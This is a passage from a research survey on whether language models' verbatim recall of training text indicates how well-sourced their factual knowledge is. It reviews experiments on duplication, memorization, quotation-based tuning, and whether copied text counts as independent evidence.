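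In the same analysis, additional copies made memorization more likely for passages below the six-duplicate cutoff but hardly mattered above it. This seems to conflict with the results of Carlini and colleagues, in which memorization kept rising up to about 900 copies. The difference may arise because the statistical model of Prashanth and colleagues also adjusted for how predictable each passage was to Pythia. Repetition makes a passage more predictable, so this adjustment may have hidden most of the effect of additional copies. Either way, the number of copies predicts differences in memorization between rare and common passages better than between common and very common ones.

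### How many recalled passages are rare

Even if models recite common passages far more readily than rare ones, there are many more rare passages to recite. How much a recitation reveals depends on both facts. Take an invented corpus of a million passages, of which 990,000 are rare and 10,000 are repeated many times. Suppose that a model can recite 0.1% of the rare passages and 30% of the repeated ones. It then recites 990 rare passages and 3,000 repeated ones, so the share of recited passages that are rare is

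990 / (990 + 3,000) ≈ 0.25.

A passage picked at random has a 99% chance of being rare. Because the model is 300 times as likely to recite a repeated passage as a rare one, about a quarter of the passages it recites are rare. Recitation is therefore strong evidence of repetition, but not proof.

The result depends heavily on the recitation rate for rare passages, which is the hardest rate to measure. If the model could recite 0.5% of them instead of 0.1%, it would recite 4,950 rare passages, and these would make up 62% of all its recitations. A small improvement in memory for rare text could therefore reverse the conclusion, so the growth of recollection in larger models matters more than its modest size suggests.

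Figures from Barmina and colleagues allow the same calculation with real passages. Multiplying each group's recall rate by its number of prompts gives the expected number of recitations. For Comma, passages that occur once account for about 8 of the 21 expected recitations per 1,000 prompts, or 39%. Their share is about 1% for OLMo 3 and about 56% for DFM Decoder on Danish text.

For all three models, a recited passage is less likely to be unique. The share of single-copy passages falls from 94% of all prompts to 39% of recitations for Comma, from 94% to 56% for DFM Decoder, and from 9% to 1% for OLMo 3. But more than half of the passages recited by DFM Decoder, the Danish model, were still single-copy, so a recited passage is not always probably common. These percentages are rough, because they depend on a handful of passages and an exact count misses near-duplicates. Nearly half of Comma's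 continuations also looked like computer code, which few people would ask a factual question about.

The tests so far gave models the opening of a training document. Barmina and colleagues also tried everyday sentences that do not occur in the corpus, which are closer to ordinary use. Fewer than 1% of the continuations contained a stretch of 50 or more tokens copied from the corpus, compared with 9–14% when the prompt was a document's opening. When the sentences were chosen to resemble the training data, 1.4–2.8% of continuations contained such a stretch, and the copied text was often boilerplate from the same genre, such as a license notice after an academic sentence.

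Some models copied much more often when given no prompt. About 41% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs contained a long copied stretch, mostly from coding exercises and other code. Unprompted outputs also included rare text, even though nobody was trying to extract it. In 6.6% of Comma's, the longest copied stretch began with 50 tokens that occur only once in the corpus, slightly more than the 5.1% when prompts were taken from documents. These were all base models, so chatbots may recite more or less often.

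### When the tester already knows that a passage is rare

A defender of the warning can limit it to rare passages, which a tester can identify by counting copies in the corpus. But that search already provides most of the information the recall test is meant to give. Suppose a tester finds the sentence about Edith Marrable on one page of the corpus and finds no other mention of her or the footbridge. The tester now knows that any knowledge the model has of the bridge rests on few documents. If the model then recites the sentence, the tester learns only that the model has absorbed it.

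A tester without the corpus is in much the same position. A web search for the sentence might turn up only the history society's page, but then the search, not the model's recall, is the evidence that the sentence is rare. It is also weaker evidence than a count of the corpus, because pages disappear from the web and companies train on text that no search engine covers.

The recitation could even be reassuring, since a model that has memorized the page is more likely to be right about the bridge than one that hasn't. For recitation to work as a warning among rare passages, the following would have to be true:

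P(wrong answer | rare and recited) > P(wrong answer | rare and not recited).

The main argument for this is that a model may fail to use memorized text when the wording changes, as in the experiments with invented biographies and machine translation. The duplication curve cannot resolve the question because it measures only which passages a model recites, not whether its answers are right.

When a model recites a rare passage, it is more plausible that the passage contributed to its answer. This helps trace the answer's source but doesn't show whether the answer is wrong.

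### References from memory

For bibliographic references, exact recall and accuracy are almost the same, because a reference is correct only if the names, title, journal and numbers are exact. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used this to study OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Niimi asked the model, which had no web access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were to papers that do not exist.

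Niimi could not search GPT-4.1's training corpus, so he used a paper's Google Scholar citation count as a proxy for how often its reference appears there. For the real papers, he scored how closely the generated reference matched the true one. This score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. The calculation covers 81 papers, although 83 of the references were to real ones. The fitted curve reached its midpoint at about 90 citations, and references to papers with more than about 1,200 citations were often nearly verbatim. For one paper with more than 75,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced all 12 author names.

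If citation counts roughly track how often a reference appears in the training data, the result counts against treating verbatim recall as a sign that knowledge rests on few documents. The references the model could recite were probably those that appeared most often in its training data, and they were also the most accurate. Errors were concentrated among less cited papers, where the model recalled part of the reference and filled in the rest.

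The titles and first authors of references became more accurate as citations rose, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names began to improve only at about 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the year had almost no relation to the count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when research on the topic was most active. An exact title is therefore little evidence that the year next to it is right. The same could happen in prose if a model recites most of a sentence and guesses the date.

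The threshold of 1,200 does not guarantee accurate recall either, since it only reflects the lowest citation count, 1,248, in a cluster of nearly perfect references. One reference in the sample combined the author list from a paper with 19,612 citations with a nonexistent title and the wrong year. The lead author had written two widely cited papers with almost identical titles, and some surveys have similar titles, so the model seems to have merged them. More repetition does not prevent this kind of error, because the competing texts are also common.

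The sample is small, from one model and one field, and GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself. Half of the references had at least 818 citations, so the sample contains relatively few obscure papers, which are the most relevant to thin grounding. Citation count is also a loose proxy for how often the model saw the exact reference. Heavily cited papers are also discussed in lectures, blogs and other papers, so the model may get their references right because the exact string was repeated, because the papers were widely discussed, or both. The prompt allowed blank fields, but it asked for a fixed format with no explanation, which discouraged the model from declining.

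### Quotation as a route to reliability

Some researchers have gone further and treated verbatim recall as something to encourage. They reason that a model has memorized a great deal of good text, and that an answer copied from that text is less likely to be made up. Such an answer is also easier to check, because a program can look up the exact words.

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tried the simplest version, which is to add an instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to a question. To measure the effect, they introduced the QUIP-Score, the share of an output's 25-character strings that occur somewhere in a chosen corpus:

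QUIP = (number of 25-character strings in the output that occur in the corpus) / (number of 25-character strings in the output).

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Whole Wikipedia pages score almost 100%, and documents from a general collection of text score about 17%, because ordinary phrases appear in many texts. A high score can therefore come from many short overlaps, and the measure is much looser than one that requires reciting 50 tokens.

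Instructions to rely on Wikipedia raised the QUIP-Score, a measure of quotation, by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and the task. The effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. With ChatGPT, the instruction that produced the most quotation overall raised the QUIP-Score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 32.8 to 37.0, and accuracy rose from 32.9% to 33.9%. The same instruction lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 77.8% to 76.6%. A prompt that introduced the answer as a direct quote from Wikipedia reduced accuracy to 27.6% on Natural Questions and 70.1% on TriviaQA, while the QUIP-Score on Natural Questions rose by only one point. For an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, accuracy on Natural Questions rose much more, by about 21% in relative terms.

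Weller and colleagues also checked 200 answers to Natural Questions by hand, 50 from each quarter of the QUIP scale. They judged 20% of the answers to be hallucinations in the quarter with the least quotation, 22% in the second, 12% in the third, and 6% in the quarter with the most. This is the most direct evidence in their paper that answers with more quotation tend to be more accurate. But the counts are small, with ten hallucinations in the lowest quarter and three in the highest.

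The pattern doesn't necessarily mean that quoting improved the answers. In another analysis, ChatGPT quoted more when the people or things in the question and answer often appeared together in the corpus. The model may quote more and make fewer errors on familiar subjects, without either causing the other. That explanation supports treating recall as a sign of frequent exposure, but it gives less support to the idea that making a model quote will make it more reliable.

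In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) later changed the model instead of the prompt, using a method they call Quote-Tuning. A model writes several answers to each question, and a program ranks them by QUIP-Score. It then pairs an answer that quotes more with one of similar length that quotes less, and further training makes the model favor the first. No person has to judge the answers, and the training doesn't directly reward accuracy.

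On Natural Questions, Quote-Tuning raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 34.9 to 54.5. In open-ended continuation of Wikipedia passages, it raised the score of a base model of the same size from 25.7 to 59.2. In one successful example, the question was who had won the most NBA MVP awards. The original model answered LeBron James, with four, and then listed Bill Russell with five. The tuned model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, partly in Wikipedia's words.

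The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, while informativeness alone fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that the tuned model declined to answer more often, which may account for some of the gain in truthfulness. Scores on four general tests of ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

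Both methods are open to the objection that a faithful quotation can repeat a false source. The QUIP-Score measures whether words occur in a corpus, so the sentence about Marrable would get the same score whether the bridge dates from 1887 or 1878. Quote-Tuning on unreliable local histories would reward the model for reproducing their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues accept this point. They credit the gain in truthfulness to Wikipedia's quality and stress that users must choose the quoted corpus carefully.

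A model can also quote text accurately and still answer the question wrong. In an example from Weller and colleagues, a model failed to give the correct ending of Smokey Bear's slogan, "Only you can prevent forest fires". When told to use Wikipedia, it included more text found there in its explanation, but its answer was still wrong.

The objection applies to common text as well as rare text. Popular misconceptions are popular partly because so many pages repeat them, and a model that recites a common myth has seen it many times. Repetition makes the wording easier to recall whether or not the claim is true, so the claim is only as reliable as the sources that repeated it.

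## A third view: an exact match reveals little about its source

Verbatim recall can indicate how many documents a model's knowledge rests on only if exact matches come from memory of the matching passage and models can recite what they have memorized. Experiments have found many exceptions to both. Models complete passages that were not in their training text, and they fail to recite passages whose content they have learned.

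### A passage that occurs once

The Stanford AI Lab describes an example in which researchers gave the language model Pythia 6.9B part of a key to medical abbreviations, ending in "AST: aspartate aminotransferase (i.e. SGOT:". The model spelled out SGOT as "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", then continued with ALT and SGPT in the same format. Its continuation matched a sequence that occurs only once in the training corpus, so by the usual test the model had memorized a passage from one document.

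The model could produce this continuation without having seen that document. AST and SGOT are two names for one liver enzyme, and ALT and SGPT are two names for another. Medical texts often mention the two enzymes together and spell out their names, so the model could learn each piece from many sources. The prompt supplied the format, and the model only had to repeat it for the enzyme that usually comes next. To check this explanation, the researchers ran a version of the model saved before training had reached the passage. It gave the same continuation, so a tester would have been wrong to take the match as a sign that the model's knowledge rested on few documents.

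The example comes from Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They estimated that 94% of the sequences Pythia 6.9B had memorized occurred at least once in every five million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole corpus. They sorted the other 6% by hand:

- 54% were templates whose variable part was already in the prompt.
- 21% were variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording.
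- 17% continued a pattern, such as a numbered list.
- 8% combined common patterns according to a rule in the prompt, as the list of enzymes does.

For some of these sequences, the earlier version of the model produced only a close variant. One exposure may therefore have supplied the last details, even if the model had learned most of the text elsewhere.

### What a model retains from one exposure

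A corpus search can miss altered copies, so Huang and colleagues also controlled exposure directly. They took 16 passages published after Pythia's corpus was compiled, resumed training two Pythia models, and inserted each passage once. Over the next 200 training steps, they tested how much of the passages the models could recite. With 128 examples per step, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited an average of 12 tokens at its best, compared with about 5 when the researchers shuffled the passages' tokens.

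Twelve tokens is far short of the 32 or 50 that most tests require, and the experiment probably overstates the effect of one exposure in ordinary training. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per step, which dilutes the effect of each one. The researchers also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to about twice its original value. They conclude that models of up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage after seeing it once. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage, so the result may not hold for the largest current models.

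Even one exposure can have an effect. In the *Hubble* experiments, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on some tests.

A model that can recite a passage may have memorized only parts of it. Huang and colleagues repeatedly inserted passages into the training of a 160-million-parameter model until it could recite long stretches of them. A control model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens. The researchers suggest that a model stores information about some of the tokens and fills in the rest with its general knowledge of language.

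### Removing a passage and training again

The most direct way to test whether a model can recite a passage it wasn't trained on is to delete the passage from the training data and train a new model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They first trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. It completed the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They then removed these 50-token passages from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the process with stricter filters that also removed partial copies.

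| Text removed from the corpus | Share of corpus kept | Passages still completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Text sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Text sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Text sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

The results were similar for models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model still reproduced 48% of the passages when exact copies were removed from its training data.

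Most of the survivors in the first row probably had near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues randomly picked six surviving passages from the three weaker filters, searched the corpus for similar text, and found near-duplicates of all six. One passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages reproduce with small differences in punctuation or wording. Another came from a site that sells essays and changes only the topic from page to page.

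Under the strictest filter, the texts that the model still completed exactly were mainly patterns, such as alphabetical indexes and multiplication tables. One was a numbered list of US presidents with their years in office. The prompt ended partway through John Adams's entry, and the model correctly added Jefferson and Madison, even though the filter had removed all text that shared five tokens in a row with the list. The model thus completed the list exactly with no matching document in its training data. The dates are widely documented, so it could have learned them from many sources in other formats.

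The strictest filter also removed almost a third of the corpus, much more than the memorized passages, so the 1.1% may understate what a model can reconstruct. But Liu and colleagues found no surviving passage that went beyond reconstructing similar text or continuing a recognizable pattern, so an exact match still shows that the training data contained something related. The proposed warning, however, has to rule out near-copies and common patterns, which most often make such matches possible.

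Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the simplest version of the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They removed all exact copies of 1,000 memorized passages and trained the model again on 210 billion tokens. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of the passages. Many of the passages the original model had memorized were software licenses or boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's invitation to look up a surname. Such texts have many near-duplicates, and a corpus six times as large as Liu and colleagues' may contain more of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not remove partial copies, so their figure is comparable only with the 40.1%.

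### Guessing, recalling and confidence

Prashanth and colleagues sorted Pythia's exact matches by how many copies each had and whether it followed a simple pattern. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, asked whether those categories involve different processes inside the model. They recorded the model's attention to earlier tokens and trained a classifier to identify a passage's category from this attention data alone. If the categories involve different processes, the classifier should tell them apart.

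It often failed to do so for passages with few copies and no obvious pattern, the ones most relevant to the warning, where it scored 64.7% out of a possible 100%. A simpler division worked much better. Dentan and colleagues counted a passage as guessed if it followed a repeating or counting pattern, or if its continuation overlapped heavily with its opening, and counted all other memorized passages as recalled. With these two categories and a third for text the model had not memorized, the lowest score was 89.0%. They conclude that a significant proportion of extractable passages are guesses, and that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion.

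The second conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model could use the same process to recall a passage it had seen three times and one it had seen a thousand times, and the classifier then couldn't separate them. Dentan and colleagues report that attention looks much the same for a software license with 50 copies as for one with 1,000, which suggests that attention doesn't reveal how many documents contain a passage either. Their "recalled" category is also whatever remains after removing the guesses that their rules can detect, so a continuation that a model works out from general knowledge will count as recalled if it doesn't repeat the opening.

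A model's confidence is no better as a sign of copying. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia 6.9B continue excerpts from 160 Wikipedia articles on technical subjects. They then searched the corpus for every six-token stretch in which the model had given each token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of the 4,701 stretches appeared in it. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, whose long names recur throughout the medical literature.

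Some of the missing stretches may have been in the corpus, because the search tool divided text into tokens differently from Pythia. About a fifth of the stretches also repeated words from the prompt, which would make them probable even if the model had not memorized them from a document. Even so, Wuhrmann and colleagues show that a model can predict a string of words with near certainty when no document in its corpus appears to contain it.

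### Models that do not recite what they have learned

A failure to recite is also weak evidence, especially when developers have trained a model not to copy. The Apertus models were trained with Goldfish loss, which excludes selected tokens from the training loss. The model still reads those tokens as context for later ones. Suppose the method excludes one token in ten, and the model can guess each excluded token half the time. A 50-token continuation contains five such tokens, so the model will get all of them right only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), even if it has learned the other 45 perfectly.

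The effect on factual knowledge should depend on how many sources a fact has. Hundreds of sentences give the year Tower Bridge opened, and the omitted tokens fall in different places in each, so the model still gets plenty of training on the year. For the footbridge, the model has only the Thornley Wick page to learn from. If the omitted token is "spring", the model may learn who paid for the footbridge and still fail the recitation test. But if it is part of "Marrable", the model may never learn the name. This prediction is based on how the method works, not on an experiment with rare facts.

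The method can fail when a text has near-duplicates. In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues continued training models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters on corrupted versions of recent texts, each about 250 tokens long. In one condition, they replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, changing the positions each time. Even the smallest model could then recite the original text, though it had never been trained on an intact copy. A model trained with Goldfish loss might therefore still recite a text that many sites reproduce with small changes, but fail to recite a page that has no copies.

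Other methods work on a model that has already been trained. ParaPO, introduced in 2025, trains a model to prefer a paraphrase of a memorized passage to the original wording. Because the paraphrase states the same facts, this training discourages the exact wording but not the knowledge. A model that fails to recite a passage after such training may only have learned to rephrase it.

Even when developers try to erase a passage, the model may keep much of it. Huang and colleagues tested three erasure methods on 90 passages memorized by a model with 125 million parameters. They altered each prompt in about 1,000 ways, by moving its start or end or replacing a word with a similar one. For two of the methods, the model could recite 22% of the passages in full with the original prompts and 56% with the best altered ones. Some altered prompts included up to 20 tokens of the text the model was supposed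 to have forgotten, which made the task easier. Still, a tester using only the original prompts would have missed many passages that the model could recite.

### Reproduction in ordinary use

In Barmina and colleagues' experiments, models copied far less after ordinary sentences than after the opening of a training document, so recitation will rarely appear in ordinary answers. After ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full, compared with 0.14–0.52% after document openings. Most full matches after ordinary sentences were short outputs such as "Thank you!"

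To compare what a model does without being pushed with what it can do, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score:

propensity = *p* / (*p* + *c*)

Here *p* is the amount of copying after a prompt that is not designed to cause it, and *c* is the amount after a document's opening. A score of 0.5 means the two are equal. When small differences in wording were allowed, document openings produced 4 to 57 times as much copying as ordinary sentences, which gives scores from 0.20 down to 0.02. For OLMo 3, *p* was 0.025 with no prompt and *c* was 0.009, so the score was about 0.74, although most of the copied text was code or boilerplate.

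The ordinary sentences were not real questions from users. But if factual questions produce as little copying as these sentences did, the lack of copied text in an answer is almost no evidence about where the answer came from.

### Memorized claims with no source document

A model can also memorize claims that appear in no document. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model writes several attempts at a question and the training makes the successful ones more likely. Usually only the final answer determines success, but the training reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning. If a model makes up the detail that Edith Marrable was a clockmaker from Bristol in its reasoning, and then correctly answers that she paid for the footbridge, the training reinforces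 both the invented detail and the correct answer.

The researchers trained six open models on questions about stories and on trivia questions. They collected false claims from the reasoning in successful attempts and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim among the options. They tested saved versions of the model from before and after it produced the claim, and scored memorization as

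*m* = (average rate of choosing the claim afterwards) − (rate just before).

The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for claims the training had reinforced, and by 0.17 points for false claims made in answer to questions the researchers had kept out of training. The models memorized claims they had retracted later in the same reasoning almost as strongly as claims they had not retracted. The effect was greatest for the hardest questions and persisted through a second pass over the training data.

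The increase is modest, and choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unaided. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the models gave the reinforced claims a higher probability when given only the question, but the researchers did not test whether the models would repeat the claims word for word. Their result means that some of what a model remembers cannot be traced to the corpus. A search for the claim about Bristol would find no documents, so a tester might conclude that the model had guessed, even though training had strengthened the claim. A recitation test could not detect this either, since there is no original passage to recite.

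### Filtering matches by length and predictability

Many of the false positives above are short or easy to predict, so a tester could discard such matches and keep the rest. One reason to do this is that the probability of a model generating a given string is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Suppose a model has never seen a passage or anything like it. If it gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.9, it will produce a particular 6-token string about 53% of the time and a 50-token string about 0.5% of the time. With a mean of 0.5, the chance of producing all 50 tokens is about one in a quadrillion. A long, unpredictable match is therefore almost impossible without some relevant training text.

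Short matches, by contrast, are common in a large corpus. While preparing their prompts, Barmina and colleagues checked 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and found 358 word for word in Comma's corpus and 826 in OLMo 3's corpus, which is more than ten times as large. Some of these matches may have come from copies of the volunteers' collection, but either way, matching such a sentence does little to identify a source.

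Predictability is harder to judge, because a model assigns high probability to any passage it has memorized. The tester needs a second model that has not seen the passage. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 and a model trained on a separate part of the same web collection. If the second model also completes the passage, the text probably follows a pattern or is widely reproduced. This test applies the logic of counterfactual memorization without retraining the model under test, although the second model's corpus may also contain the passage.

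A strict version of the filter would discard a lot of genuine memorization, because text that is easy to predict is often easier to memorize. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 50-character snippets that matched text on the web were more predictable on average than snippets that did not. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models memorized normal passages better than shuffled ones after a single exposure.

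The filter also doesn't remove near-duplicates. The Sixth Amendment is long, and its eighteenth-century wording would be hard to guess, but it appears on a great many pages. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with passages of 100 tokens instead of 50, the retrained model could still complete similar amounts and kinds of text. Greater length makes a chance match less likely, but it doesn't show how many documents contain the text. If a model recited 50 tokens of the Thornley Wick page, the match would pass both tests whether or not 200 travel sites had copied the page.

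## Whether copies teach a model as much as independent accounts

A thousand web pages may contain the same passage because they all copied one original. A model trained on them can recite the passage because it has seen it so often, even though everything it knows about the subject comes from that one source. People who take recall as a sign of abundant evidence and people who take it as a warning can therefore both be right about the same passage, because the first group is counting documents and the second is counting independent sources.

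Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, since their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies fell outside it. Of the 150 matched pairs they labeled with the help of an AI assistant, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the others were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login pages. The search also missed all 600 rewrites produced by three language models, though it linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals.

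### What a copy is worth as evidence

Suppose a reader puts the odds that Edith Marrable paid for the footbridge at 1 to 100, then finds a report that she did. If such a report is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the odds to 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%. If 16 writers worked from separate records and their mistakes are unrelated, their reports together multiply the starting odds by 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, and the claim becomes practically certain. But if 15 of the reports are copies of the first, the odds stay at 3 to 100, because the copies would exist whether or not the first report was true. Four original reports with three copies each would multiply the starting odds by 3⁴, or 81, for a probability of about 45%.

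A copy does carry some evidence if the person who made it checked the claim or went back to the source. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, simulated cases of this kind (in computing, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many). Each run had a hidden number, one or more sources that measured it with some error, and 16 reports that each read a source with a further error of their own. Bara divided the reports among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources. If *m* reports all read the same source, their combined precision, a measure of how narrowly they pin down the hidden number, is

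precision = *m* / (*ν*² + *mσ*²).

Here *σ*² is the variance of the source's error and *ν*² is the variance of each report's own error. Bara set both to 1. A single report then has a precision of 0.5, and 16 reports on one source have a precision of 0.94, slightly less than the precision of 1 that two independent reports have. Adding more reports on that source never raises the precision above 1. Sixteen reports on 16 sources have a precision of 8.

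Those reports are like 16 people's notes on the same ledger. Comparing the notes removes the note-takers' own mistakes, but not errors in the ledger itself. Comparing exact reprints of one person's notes removes neither kind of error, because every reprint contains the same ones.

An analyst who assumes that all 16 reports are independent is equally confident however many sources they came from. In the runs with one source, this analyst's 95% ranges contained the hidden number only 52% of the time. Bara then repeated the test with a small language model that read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. The ranges contained the true figure 40% of the time when all 16 readings came from one memo and 93% of the time when they came from 16 memos.

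The reports themselves may not reveal whether one was copied from the other. Suppose two reports agree, and each comes from a writer who is right 70% of the time. Their shared claim has a 70% chance of being true if one writer copied the other, and about an 84% chance if they worked independently. The reports are the same in both cases, so, as Bara proves, no rule that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both. A language model in training faces much the same problem, because some articles credit a news agency, but a copied page doesn't have to name its source.

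### Repeating the same words

Training adjusts a model to predict text, not to weigh evidence, so copies may affect the model differently from how they should affect a reader's beliefs. Researchers have studied this mostly by rewording a fact while keeping its origin the same. Their results show what a model gains from varied wording, but not what it gains from independent sources.

More repetition did not help the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person. The largest model was trained on each biography 1,350 times and still could not answer most questions about people when its training had included no questions about them.

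Rewording and reordering together had made the facts usable, and each also helped on its own. Accuracy was about 10% with a single version of each biography, 41% with five reworded versions that kept the sentences in the same order, and 70% with five different orders of the same six sentences and no rewording. Shuffling the sentences adds no evidence that a biography is true, but it helps because the model has to link each fact to the person's name.

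A model can also learn to use a fact by training on text about other facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, though each person had only one biography. Including varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also raised accuracy for people with a single biography.

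Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated this effect with invented countries and capitals. They trained one copy of a 410-million-parameter model on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and another copy on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both models on 1,000 new facts, written only as statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts tested. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both models' training, the model trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%.

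Training the first model on the new facts for four times as long left it at 0%, so more repetition did not help here either. Practice with other facts helped, even when those facts were wrong or about something else. Models that had practiced on currencies got 90% of the new capitals right in list form, and models that had practiced on incorrect capitals got 64%. But for the prompt "X's capital is", even the model trained on five forms got only 16.5% right.

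These results weaken the idea that a model can't use a fact it has seen in only one wording. A modern chatbot has trained on a great many questions about other subjects, so it may be able to answer a question about Marrable after training on 200 identical copies of the village page. If it fails, the cause may be the form of the question rather than a weak memory of the page.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a similar gap in newer models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They taught the models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples. The lenient score counted any answer that included the relevant fact, while the strict score counted only correct answers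 to the question asked. After training on repeated statements, the models scored 26–28 percentage points higher on the lenient measure than on the strict one, so they could often state the fact without applying it. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3–4 points.

They also taught the 4-billion-parameter model 20 facts in sequence and then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned every fact from a repeated statement, and 46% when it had learned every fact from varied examples. The repetitive training seems to have damaged the model's use of what it already knew, rather than the varied wording having protected facts from being forgotten. In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. Accuracy on the first fact was 44–48%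 when the later facts had varied examples and 8–9% when they were repeated statements. The type of training used for the first fact made no clear difference.

In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in the median case, it kept 69% of the increase that training had produced in the statement's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability it gave to those words). So a model can still give a sentence a higher probability than it did before training, even when it can no longer answer any question about it.

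In all of these experiments the facts took up most or all of the training text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, came closer to normal conditions by resuming the original training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted invented passages into the ordinary training text, one exposure every 100 steps. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some in ten different paraphrases, and some once. They tracked the log-probability of key phrases in the original sentence, in a paraphrase of it, and in a new sentence that combined several facts from the passage.

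Each exposure raised the log-probability, which then declined until the next exposure. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases in all three settings, including the new sentences, but the model usually forgot faster after copies. For the original sentences, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 500 billion tokens, the rate of forgetting was 0.25 after copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. By the end of the experiment, 2,000 steps after the first exposure, the gains from copies and paraphrases were similar.

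When the model saw identical copies of a sentence, it improved more on that sentence than on a paraphrase. When the wording varied, this difference almost disappeared. Copies therefore improve a model's grasp of the content, but they improve its memory for the wording more, which fits the link between duplication and recitation.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact if each gain from seeing it fades before the next exposure. If so, copying could determine whether a model learns an obscure fact. The gain from a single page about the footbridge might fade, while 200 copies scattered through the corpus might renew it often enough for the model to learn what the history society wrote, including its mistakes.

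### Fact lists and invented events

A plain list of facts, like a passage copied word for word, has little variety, since it states each fact once in a fixed format. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether such lists teach facts well, using *FictionalQA*, whose events, people and places they had a language model invent. They began with 100 short premises and expanded each into a structured list of facts. From each list they generated documents in five styles: news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then wrote questions about the documents and kept those that a strong model could not answer without reading the documents.

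They continued training several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of ordinary web text and invented text, with the invented text averaging 5% of each batch. In earlier trials with 50% or 100% invented text, the models had memorized the wording and shown no sign of more general learning.

To see what carried over to new text, the researchers divided the material in several ways. In the document split, they held back one document of each style for every event, so the models trained on all the events but not all the documents. In the style split, they held back every news article or every blog post. In the event split, they held back every document on one third of the events. A final version used the fact lists instead of the documents and also held back a third of the events.

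The models memorized the fact lists fastest, but their predictions of the held-back lists hardly improved. When they trained on documents, their predictions of the held-back documents improved for a while before getting worse. Accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions followed the same order. It rose most after training on the document and style splits, less after the event split, and least after the fact lists, even though the models had memorized most of them.

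This suggests that varied text teaches facts and uniform text teaches wording, although the results for the event split raise doubts about whether the scores measure knowledge of facts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved by 13.4 points (from 31.9% to 45.3%) on questions about events it had trained on, and by 12.9 points (from 30.5% to 43.4%) on questions about events it had never seen. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from something other than the facts of the particular events.

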